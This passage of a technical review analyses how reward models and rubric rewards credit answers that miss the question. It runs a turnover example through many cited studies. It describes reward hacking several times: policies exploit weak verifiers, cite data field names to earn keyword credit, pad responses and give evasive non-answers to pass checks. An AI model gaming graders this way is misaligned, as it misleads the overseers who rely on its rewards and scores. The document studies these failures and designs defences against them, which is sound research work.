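Xu and colleagues found that deleting the question has little effect, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that changing it has a large effect. Both can be true because a missing question can't conflict with the answer. Given only "Turnover was 30% and is now 22%, so it fell by eight points," a reward model can infer the question and check the subtraction. If the question is "How many offices does the company have?", the same answer is plainly wrong. Xu and colleagues' results with wrong questions fit this explanation.

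Mathematical problems are especially easy to guess from their solutions, which tend to repeat the problem's numbers and unknown quantity. The reward model also ranked only attempts at the same problem. Some were wrong, but few would have been about something else, so the reward model rarely needed the question to catch a change of subject. An experiment like this can't measure how often a reward model would choose a good answer to a different question.

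When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced all the prompts with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond," the reward models' scores no longer showed which prompts had received good responses. The correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts, and between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction.

The test with related prompts is the closest match to the manager's reply, because it keeps the response and changes what the prompt asks for. All six reward models lowered their scores when the prompt changed, but a response that misses the question can still score higher than the alternatives. Suppose the recruiters reply scores 2.0 standard deviations above the average for "What did you do about turnover?", and the bare answer "Eight points" scores only 0.5 above the average for "By how much did turnover fall?"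 because it is so short. The recruiters reply could lose 1.4 standard deviations on the second question and still outscore "Eight points".

| If the recruiters reply loses | Its score for "by how much" | Score of "Eight points" | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08, as with Tulu 3 | 0.92 | 0.5 | Recruiters |
| 2.55, as with Skywork (Llama 3.1) | −0.55 | 0.5 | "Eight points" |

The starting scores are invented, but the losses are the smallest and largest in the test. The effect on training depends on whether the penalty for missing the question is larger than the bonus for everything else the reply does well, which neither team measured directly.

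### The appeal of structure, length and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured several of these bonuses in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o rewrite responses to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest of the content roughly the same. For each feature, they compared the choices of four reward models and three language-model judges with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs.

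The models preferred the more structured version, usually one with a list, in 89.5% of the pairs. They preferred the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five features, which also included jargon and flattery, the models disagreed with the human majority in an average of 39.4% of the pairs.

A reward model's strong preference isn't always an error, because people may share it. People also liked lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of the pairs for structure. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. They chose flattering responses about as often as people did, but often for different questions, so they disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of the pairs.

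The result for vagueness seems to contradict the one for Eva-4B, which scored specific answers too highly. Bharadwaj and colleagues call a response vague if it makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones. Their example is a reply that says exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being. The specific alternative explains that exercise reduces fat around the organs and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims are harder to prove wrong, so the people who compared the training responses may have penalized them less. They also cite Park and colleagues (2024), who found a bias toward concreteness.

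The evidence doesn't support a simple rule that graders reward detail. Eva-4B and the reward models were trained differently and judged different kinds of text, but both made the mistake of giving credit for a quality of the reply that didn't depend on the question. The recruiters reply could earn that credit in two ways without containing the figure. Names and dates would make it look specific, and a bulleted list of "better hiring, stronger training, improved support and a healthier culture" would make it look comprehensive.

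Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two responses had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have learned stronger versions of these preferences. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's.

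To correct this, the researchers took responses that people had rejected, rewrote them to add one of the features, and trained the reward models to keep rejecting them. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure, because the models now undervalued lists that people liked. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models' performance on a general test of reward models barely changed.

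A developer could use the same method for answers that miss the question, pairing "Eight points" with a detailed, well-organized list of recruiters and training the reward model to score the figure higher. For the question "What did you do about turnover?", the developer would have to reverse the preference, or the model might just learn to score lists of actions lower. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't try this, since their rewriting was meant to change only the chosen feature, not whether the response answered the question.

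## Writing completeness into a reward

A developer who doesn't trust a general reward model to detect an unanswered question can write completeness into the reward. The simplest way is a different scoring rule for each kind of answer. A developer can also score completeness separately, list what the answer must contain, or test whether someone could answer the question after reading only the response.

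### A scoring rule for each kind of answer

In *SurgQ-VLM*, Makwana and Mantravadi (2026) trained a model to answer questions about 30-second video clips of gallbladder operations. The questions call for five kinds of answer, and the main part of the reward scores each kind by a different rule.

| Kind of answer | Example question | Main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is the grasper in use? | 1 for a match, otherwise 0 |
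| One label | Which phase of the operation is this? | 1 if the response contains at least half of the label's main words, otherwise 0 |
| Several labels | Which instruments are in use? | F1 for the items named |
| A count | How many different actions occur? | Lower the larger the error |
| An event and its time | When does the next phase begin? | Depends on both content and timing |

For a true count c and an answer ĉ, the score is:

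1 − min(1, |ĉ − c| / max(c, 1))

If the true count is 3, "two" scores 0.67 and "none" scores 0. If turnover fell by eight points, the formula would give 0.75 to "six points" and 0 to any answer of sixteen points or more.

For an event and its time, let k be the share of the expected keywords in the response and τ the accuracy of its timing, with a tolerance of two seconds. The score is:

0.2 × (k + τ)/2 + 0.8 × k × τ

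A response scores 1 if it gets both the event and the time right, and 0.1 if it gets only one of them right. Under this rule, a manager who answered "When did turnover fall?" with the correct date for the hiring of recruiters would score only 0.1.

The rule for single labels is much easier to exploit. It ignores extra words, so a response that named every phase of the operation would score 1.

A smaller part of the reward gave credit when the model's written reasoning mentioned a number of seconds or a video frame, or used words such as "before" and "transition". Such wording often accompanies a good answer about time, but it earned credit whether or not the time was right. In a pilot run, the model learned to earn this credit by citing the names of data fields in the annotations behind the questions. Makwana and Mantravadi cut the weight of this part from 0.2 to 0.05, and another part of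 the reward penalized such phrases.

Training with the full reward raised the share of expected keywords in the model's answers from 75.4% to 77.9%. With a single pass-or-fail rule in place of the five, the model reached only 75.9%. That rule gave every response the same score in about 70% of the groups, so the model learned nothing from them. These results support matching the rule to the kind of answer. But when Makwana and Mantravadi kept the five rules and dropped only the penalty for very long responses, the model reached 76.0%, so the rules don't explain the gain by themselves.

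The timing rule may also have contributed less than the results suggest. Keyword accuracy on questions about events and times rose by 5.1 points, but the largest gain, 8.2 points, came on questions such as which instrument was in use at second 13. The reference answers to these questions contain no time, so the timing rule has nothing to check. The score on one type of yes/no question fell by 3.9 points. Makwana and Mantravadi attribute this drop to the reward for step-by-step reasoning, which conflicts with giving a short answer.

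They generated all their questions from templates, so they always knew which rule to apply. With real questions, a developer would first have to identify the question core, and a program that relied on grammar alone could apply the wrong rule.

Du and colleagues also vary the rule by type of answer in their reward for questions about past conversations. Multiple-choice answers must match exactly, while a duration can differ from the reference by a set tolerance. If the tolerance were one day, "12 days" would be accepted when the reference is "13 days". A response that orders events gets credit for each event in the right position. This can be harsh, because moving the first of four events to the end puts every event in the wrong position, even though half the pairs are still in order.

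A format rule can give a correct answer no reward. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on questions for Indian entrance exams. The scoring program accepts a numeric answer within about 1% of the reference, but multiplies the result by a format score, which is 0 if the final answer has fewer than 100 characters. "By eight percentage points" would therefore earn nothing, even if it were correct. The researchers added this rule because the model had been giving students correct answers without explaining them. The rule is reasonable for a tutor, but a model trained with it to answer analysts would learn to pad its answers.

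Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) had a different problem with length in *SanSi*. SanSi is a model that assigns probabilities to a list of options instead of writing text. They used it as the only reward for training a second model to answer questions about short passages. The second model wrote eight answers to each question, SanSi assigned a probability to each distinct answer, and that probability was the answer's reward. The share of correct answers rose from 37.0% to 52.1%.

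The answers also grew from 2.6 to 3.6 words on average, partly because the reward couldn't favor the shorter of two correct answers. Two answers counted as the same option if their word overlap, measured by F1, was at least 0.8. "Dr. Socrates" and "Dr. Socrates (1935)" have an F1 of exactly 0.8, so they earned the same reward. The extra words were mostly harmless here, but the rule could also treat longer answers that contradict each other as the same. "By eight percentage points last year" and "by nine percentage points last year" share five of their six words, which gives an F1 of 0.83.

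### A separate score for completeness

An earlier approach was to train a reward model specifically for completeness. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers mark the errors in a language model's long answers and trained three reward models on these marks. The first scored the relevance of each part of a sentence, the second scored the accuracy of each sentence, and the third scored the completeness of the whole response, since no single sentence can show what the others leave out. The researchers then trained a policy on a weighted sum of the three scores.

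One of their illustrations shows how this can go wrong. Asked whether water boils quicker at high altitudes, a model wrongly replies that it takes longer, then correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. The response gets −0.5 and +0.5 for the accuracy of its two sentences, +0.3 for the relevance of each, and +0.3 for completeness. With equal weights these add up to +0.9 even though the answer is wrong, because the sentence that answers the question counts no more than the one that explains it.

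Wu and colleagues also found that raising the score from one of the three reward models can lower the score from another. Cutting a doubtful phrase can improve relevance but remove something the answer needs, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give each score.

A general completeness model also has to infer what each new question requires. Developers now often state the requirements in a rubric instead, so whoever writes the rubric has to identify them.

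### Writing the criteria

The data company Surge AI uses human experts to write rubrics. Its paper *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who summarizes a Spanish economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based only on the wording of the request would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. To avoid this, the experts read several responses to the prompt and restate in their own words what the user wants and why before writing the criteria.

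For the turnover question, the restatement might be "The analyst wants the size of the fall in annual turnover, to compare the company with its rivals." This makes clear that a list of recruiters is not an answer and that a figure for only one office wouldn't be enough.

Mehta and colleagues recommend putting the correct answer into factual criteria, so that the judge can check it without remembering it. "States that turnover fell by eight percentage points" is therefore better than "gives the correct figure". They also warn against splitting criteria too finely. Suppose an author split the turnover criterion into three: the response says that turnover fell, gives the change in percentage points, and gives the number as eight. The wrong answer "It fell by twenty percentage points" would then earn two thirds of the credit.

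The experts also test each criterion on the judge. They grade a reference response by hand and check that the judge gives the same verdict. Then they edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation, so the author had to specify that only repeated initial sounds in stressed syllables counted. For the turnover criterion, an author could replace "eight" with "twelve", and then replace the whole figure with the recruiters.

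Liu and Wang (2026) argue in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* against deriving criteria from responses. Comparing responses can miss a requirement that all of them meet or all of them fail. If every sampled response describes recruiters, the comparison may produce criteria about recruiters and none about the figure. Their rubric writer is a language model that sees only the request and reasons about what the user wants to receive, what is compulsory, and how a response could fail while seeming relevant. Surge AI's experts read responses first, but restating the user's intent gives them some protection against missing such requirements.

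Liu and Wang then trained their rubric writer further, rewarding rubrics that led a judge to choose the response people preferred. The new rubrics predicted people's choices better but were less faithful to the task. This matters for completeness because people can prefer a fluent response that doesn't answer the question.

### Adding up the criteria

Most rubric rewards start from a weighted sum. Let wᵢ be the weight of criterion i, and let sᵢ be 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is:

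R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, combines scores for broader qualities in the same way. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 when each score is in that range.

Suppose a rubric for "By how much did turnover fall?" gives the figure a weight of 3 and four contextual details a weight of 1 each: the recruiters, the training, their cost and the state of the job market. A reply with only the four details scores 4/7, or 0.57, while a reply with only the figure scores 3/7, or 0.43. Training a model on this reward would therefore favor the reply that doesn't answer the question.

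*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that a missing element changes the reward by exactly its weighted share. Leaving out the figure lowers the reward by 3/7 whatever else the response contains, and four extra points more than offset that loss. This property also makes weighted sums attractive for training, because a pass-or-fail check gives at most two different rewards while this rubric gives eight, so the responses in a group are less likely to tie.

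Raising the figure's weight above 4 would fix the ranking here, but the weight needed grows with the number of criteria. Mehta and colleagues' rubrics have a median of 19 criteria. In a rubric of that length, if the other 18 criteria each had a weight of 1, the figure would need a weight above 18 to outweigh them combined.

Grouping doesn't solve the problem either. Under the all-or-nothing grouping in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a response gets a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in it. If the four contextual points form one group, the reply with all four still scores 4/7 and the bare figure 3/7.

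### Making the figure a condition

A gate solves it by multiplying the whole sum by the verdict on the figure:

R_gated = s_figure × R

The reply with only the four points now scores 0, while the bare figure keeps its 3/7.

| Reply | Weighted sum | Four points grouped | Gate on the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four points, no figure | 4/7 | 4/7 | 0 |
| Figure only | 3/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| Figure and two points | 5/7 | 3/7 | 5/7 |
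| Figure and all four points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Several recent designs work this way. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by the verdicts on constraints that it adds to prevent reward hacking. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, subtracts 1 from the weighted sum for each mandatory criterion that a response fails and sets any negative result to 0. Since the weighted sum can't exceed 1, failing even one mandatory criterion reduces the score to 0, as a gate would.

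*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate so that extra criteria can't offset a failure on an essential one. The gate sets the reward to 0 if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, but a response that partly meets just one can still pass.

Suppose the figure is the only essential criterion, and a reply of "between five and ten points" gets half credit for it. If the reply also includes all four contextual points, it scores (1.5 + 4)/7, or 0.79, before the researchers' rescaling step. The exact figure alone scores 0.43. The gate stops extra detail from replacing an answer, but a vague answer with enough detail can still outscore an exact one.

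Liu and Wang separate hard rules, which are compulsory, from principles, which concern quality. Each hard rule that a response meets adds 1 to its score. The judge rates the response from 0 to 100 on each principle, and the average rating, divided by 101, is added to the score. If giving the figure is the only hard rule, a response with just the figure scores 1, while one that omits it but makes four perfect contextual points scores 100/101, or 0.99.

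Under this formula, a response with the figure always scores higher than one without it, but the gap can be as small as 0.01. For example, a group might contain four responses: the figure with perfect context (1.99), the bare figure (1), perfect context without the figure (0.99), and a useless reply (0). The average is 0.995. The bare figure is 0.005 above it and the reply with only context is 0.005 below it, so the training update is nearly the same for both.

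A softer alternative is to combine the rubric score with a separate reward for the final answer, as *V-Rubrics* (2026) does for questions about images. If the answer reward makes up a share α of the total, a response with only the figure outscores one with only the four contextual points whenever α is above 1/8. Unlike a gate, this method can still distinguish among responses that all lack the figure, but those responses also still earn some reward.

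### When no figure exists

Gates are most harmful when the question has no available answer. Suppose the company has never measured its turnover. A response that says so doesn't state a figure, so it scores 0 even if it includes all four contextual points. If the criterion accepts any figure, an invented one scores at least 3/7, and the policy learns to make figures up. If the judge instead checks figures against the company's records, no figure can pass, so every response scores 0 and the policy learns nothing.

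Removing the criterion creates a different problem. *Bank-World* calculates its weights only over the criteria that apply. Without the criterion for the figure, the four contextual points have a total weight of 4, and a reply that contains them scores 4/4 even if it doesn't tell the analyst that there is no figure.

The developer should therefore replace the criterion with "says that the company has no figure", keeping the same weight and gate. Someone would first have to check the records for each prompt before training. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) trains on pairs of prompts that differ in one fact, with a rubric adjusted to each. A developer could likewise pair a company that measured its turnover with one that didn't, so that neither "eight points" nor "nobody has measured it" would always earn the reward.

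Gan and colleagues train their scorer, SanSi, to spread its probability evenly over the options when the evidence doesn't support any of them, so that no guess should earn more than another. But when they removed the key evidence from 382 test cases, SanSi still committed to an option in 17.5% of them.

### Penalizing evasive answers

In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added an explicit penalty for evasion. They trained one model to write answers that a set of documents didn't support, and another to detect them. The writer earned a higher reward the more often the detector missed its answer, as long as the detector caught it at least once in ten attempts.

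Yang and colleagues also had to make sure that these answers were false. They rewarded an answer only if it left out the correct answer or named something that appeared in neither the question nor the documents. The writer soon learned to pass this check by refusing to answer or writing something trivial. Such replies leave out the correct answer but contain no false claim for the detector to find, so the researchers gave each one a reward of −1.

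Their aim of producing convincing falsehoods is the opposite of training a helpful policy, but the same loophole applies to both. A reward that only penalizes faults scores a harmless non-answer as highly as a good answer.

To find evasive replies, Yang and colleagues search for words typical of refusals and ask a language model to identify trivial or evasive answers. The reply about recruiters isn't a refusal, so the keyword search would miss it. The language model would have to compare the reply with the question, the step at which the classifier trained on EvasionBench made its mistakes.

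A poorly designed penalty for evasion can also encourage guessing. Suppose a right figure scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an evasive reply −1, and the grader counts "I don't have the figure" as evasive. A policy would then score higher by guessing than by giving that reply, however unlikely the guess was to be right. If a wrong figure instead scored −1 and an honest "I don't have the figure" scored 0, guessing would score higher on average only when the policy was more than 50% likely to be right. The grader would still have to distinguish honest admissions from evasive replies.

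Du and colleagues' reward can accidentally give the policy an incentive to write unreadable responses. It gives −0.5 to a response that the program can't read, but a readable response that fails on the answer, the evidence and the dates can score even lower.

### Checking that the answer is there

All the designs that use a judge depend on it to give credit only for what the response contains, and Fan and Yoon found that judges often fail to do this. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether this depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

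To measure this problem, the researchers took 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria, and GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the graders gave credit for 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Removing the required content therefore lowered the share of criteria credited, but by far too little. A gate would not help in these cases, because the judge would pass a response that lacked the answer.

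Fan and Yoon therefore have the judge give three scores for each criterion, and use the lowest:

- **Satisfaction:** whether the response correctly meets the requirement.
- **Coverage:** whether the required information or action is in the response at all.
- **Support:** whether the response and the permitted evidence back it up.

The reply about recruiters should get 0 for coverage of the figure. The reply "twenty points" would cover the figure but fail on satisfaction. However, the same judge gives all three scores, so one misreading can affect them all.

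For figures and dates, Yu and colleagues replace the judge's opinion in the final step with a program. A language model extracts the value from the response, and the program compares it with the reference. The language model can't see the reference, because it might copy the right value from there instead of finding it in the response. This method would catch most replies about recruiters, but the extractor could still take the wrong number and let "We hired eight recruiters" pass as a fall of eight points.

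### Testing what a reader can learn

Fan and Yoon also test completeness more directly, by checking whether someone who has only the response can answer questions about the case. The reader is a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. The test has four steps:

1. Before training, a language model turns the facts behind the rubric into multiple-choice questions with four options. A separate check confirms that exactly one option is right and that the options exclude one another.
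2. The reader tries each question without seeing any response. The researchers keep only questions that it gets wrong, so that general knowledge or clues in the wording aren't enough.
3. During training, the reader sees the policy's response and must choose an option using only what the response contains.
4. The weighted share of right answers, multiplied by 0.3, adds to the rubric reward.

For the turnover question, the options might be two, five, eight and fifteen points. The response "eight points" lets the reader choose correctly. The reply about recruiters gives the reader no reason to prefer any option. The reader still has to pick one, and since it was wrong without a response, it will probably be wrong again.

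This is close to picking a cell of a partition. The four options are the cells, and a complete response rules out all but one.

The original question has many more cells than the test has options, so the test can accept partial answers. If the options include both eight and fifteen, a reader told "by more than five points" has to guess between them. If the options are two, three, five and eight, the same reply is enough to choose eight. The wrong options therefore determine how precise a response has to be. A developer who needs the exact figure should offer wrong options close to it, such as seven, nine and ten.

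The test doesn't determine which facts matter most. Fan and Yoon write questions for the facts behind every criterion, so the turnover example would also have questions about the four contextual points. The table shows the combined reward in two cases, one where the questions have the same weights as the criteria and one where the only question is about the figure. It leaves out some adjustments that Fan and Yoon make to the rubric score.

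| Reply | Questions on every criterion | Question on the figure only |
|---|---|---|
| Four points, no figure | 0.57 + 0.3 × 0.57 = 0.74 | 0.57 + 0 = 0.57 |
| Figure only | 0.43 + 0.3 × 0.43 = 0.56 | 0.43 + 0.3 = 0.73 |

If the reader is asked about every criterion, the reply that doesn't answer the question still wins, because the reader just confirms that its four points are there, which was never in doubt. Asking only about the figure is enough for the better answer to win without a gate.

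A response also passes as long as the reader finds the answer, however hard it was to find. A response could bury "eight points" in a long account of recruiters and still pass. Fan and Yoon reduce the rubric part of the reward for padded or off-topic responses, but by no more than half.

Causal questions are harder to test this way because an outcome can have several causes. If the possible causes are the recruiters, the training and the job market, each may or may not have contributed. That makes eight combinations, and four options can cover only half of them. The developer also has to specify whether the question asks for one cause or all the major ones.

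## What models learn when they are rewarded for completeness

A flaw in a reward does harm only if the policy learns to exploit it during training. In 2026, several teams trained policies on rubric rewards, then graded them with stricter judges or on criteria not used in training. The policies learned to cover more rubric items, but in medicine they also got worse at telling people what they needed to know.

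### Credit that stronger judges reject

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that a verifier marked as met. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak verifier and another with a strong one. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on about 92% of verdicts in each subject.

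The panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and was not used in training. It graded the same responses against the same rubrics, so any gap between its score and the reward came from the verifier's judgments.

The researchers then looked at the criteria for which a policy had only just started to earn credit. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and gave each criterion i, with weight wᵢ, two values:

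- Nᵢ is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise.
- Jᵢ is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise.

The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ wᵢNᵢJᵢ / Σ wᵢNᵢ

Suppose a policy newly earns credit for giving the turnover figure (weight 3) and two contextual details (weight 1 each). The panel accepts the details but unanimously rejects the figure, because the response only mentions "a large fall". The exploitation rate is then 3/5, or 60%.

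Under the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. With policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate rose about as much in medicine under the weak verifier, so using a more capable policy didn't prevent the problem.

The policies also made real progress. In medicine under the weak verifier, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 before falling to 0.36. Because the exploitation rate is a share of new credit, it can rise either because a policy exploits more errors or because it stops finding real improvements.

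Exploitation rates also depend on who does the checking. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a benchmark that tests rubrics on impossible tasks, reports exploitation rates of 33.3%, 66.7% or 75.6% for the same 45 rubrics, depending only on how the researchers set up the final check. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same panel for both verifiers, so the difference between the two is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

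Few developers can afford three leading models to check every training run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the policy learns what the rubrics require. In training with the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the verifier's score kept rising until the end.

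In this test, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when it could see the medical criteria, about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak verifier reached without them. The untrained model could already write most of what the rubrics required, but it needed the criteria to select what the graders wanted.

### What the verifiers missed

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. The examples in the table are invented.

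| Error | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | 32.9% | Gives the size of the fall and its dates | "Eight points." |
| Topic match only | 21.1% | States that turnover fell by eight points | "Our recruiters worked hard on turnover." |
| Inferred content | 17.9% | States that turnover fell | "We hired recruiters and improved training." |
| Missing support | 16.6% | Says that the fall will last and explains why | "The fall will last." |
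| Related concept | 8.3% | Gives the fall in turnover | "Absences fell by eight points." |
| Too few items | 3.1% | Names three causes | "Recruiters and training." |

The verifiers' most common error was to accept a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them, even though their instructions said to accept it only if every part held. Matching on topic alone is the error most likely to give the reply about recruiters credit for a figure, and it resembles Eva-4B's mistake on earnings calls.

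The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind of error was nearly the same. These proportions also barely changed between subjects or during training. A developer who switches to a better verifier should therefore expect fewer errors of the same kinds.

Telling the judge which tricks to look for can reduce them. A judge prompt in *OPD Before RL* (2026) has the judge answer two questions about each criterion: whether an ordinary grader would mark it as met, and whether the response still deserves credit after shortcuts are discounted. One listed shortcut is planning an answer without giving it. For example, the sentence "A full answer should state the fall in percentage points" mentions everything the criterion requires but doesn't give the figure.

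### More topics, worse answers

Better verification didn't fully solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the untrained model. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, judges from the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
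| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the judges' scale defined it as covering all the relevant topics. A response can answer the core of a question without that breadth. For example, "Eight points" answers "By how much did turnover fall?" but would probably get a low completeness rating. The relevance scale, which measured whether a response stayed focused on the question, is closer to measuring whether it answered the question, and relevance fell by more than a point.

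The judges' instructions may have widened the gap, because they required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The rule is sensible for medical advice, but it means the judges without a rubric weren't neutral about length.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were too one-sided. Presence-based criteria, which a response meets by containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that required the judge to check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

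On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the same policy's overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted content. The smaller drop fits the explanation, but HealthBench also has different prompts. The researchers say their evidence is correlational because they never trained a policy on rubrics with a different balance.

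### Coverage and appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the study with the feverish baby, measured the same kind of split with two sets of medical criteria. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, the kind of score developers usually report. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

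After Qwen3-4B was trained on a weighted sum of criteria, its coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a model twice the size, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the smaller model's training was repeated, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps, so stopping early would have prevented only part of the loss.

The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave these scores. On a separate set of answers labeled by physicians, its agreement with them was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on complex responses, so its scores are a reasonable but imperfect substitute for a doctor's judgment.

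### What the reward pays for

The trained policy's behavior was partly predictable from the reward. The table gives fuller results from the edit test described earlier, which measured how changes to the untrained model's answers affected the reward. The figures are in points out of 100, for the usual weighted sum and for two alternatives that group the criteria.

| Change to the answer | Weighted sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
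|---|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The weighted sum gave points for a concrete name but not for a general topic. If the turnover rubric worked the same way, adding "exit interviews" would raise the reward, while adding "retention matters" would not. The needless test did not lower the score because no criterion prohibited it.

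The penalty for deleting the key advice may have been small because the criterion for it had little weight, the original answer already failed that criterion, or the judge didn't notice the deletion. The last explanation is plausible because Fan and Yoon's graders often gave credit for content that was no longer there. With grouped rewards, padding earned less reward, but the penalty for deletion stayed small. Even ProRubric took off only 2.2 points for a missing recommendation.

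### Grouping criteria

ProRubric, the researchers' own method, sorts a checklist into two to five of the all-or-nothing groups described earlier. For a prompt from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it sorted 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing the emergency, listing possible causes, describing the examination, and communicating clearly.

Grouping changes how much a policy gains by improving on one criterion. Let pᵢ be the probability that a response meets criterion i, and suppose the criteria are independent. If pᵢ rises by Δ, the expected reward rises by:

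(group's weight / total weight) × Δ × (product of pⱼ for all other criteria j in the group)

If a rubric has three equally weighted criteria and a policy raises its probability of meeting the third from 0.5 to 1, its expected reward under a weighted sum rises by 0.5/3, or about 0.17, regardless of the other two. If the three criteria instead form one group that is rewarded only when all of them are met, the gain depends on the other two. It is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.41, when the policy meets each of them with probability 0.9, but only 0.005 when that probability is 0.1. Grouping therefore rewards an added detail mainly when it completes an otherwise good answer.

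ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group. A response that meets the clause gets no credit for that group, whatever else it contains. In the car accident case, a response fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent. For turnover, the clause might be "fails if the reader has to search for the figure". These clauses help explain why, in the table above, a needless test lowers the score by 5.8 points under ProRubric but by only 1.4 when the original criteria are grouped without failure clauses.

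The researchers trained medical policies with many versions of the reward. The KL penalty in the table lowers the reward as a policy's writing drifts from the original model's.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
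| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the weighted sum and also improved coverage, but appropriateness remained 17.3 points below the untrained model's. One reason is that a policy can still add up credit from different groups, so extra material can still raise its reward. Two judges that compared the answers without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric had helped. The untrained model won 33% of the decided comparisons according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 80% according to GPT-5.6-luna.

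Strict grouping wasn't essential either. In medicine, having the judge read the original checklist and give one overall score worked about as well as ProRubric. None of these rewards gives separate credit for individual criteria.

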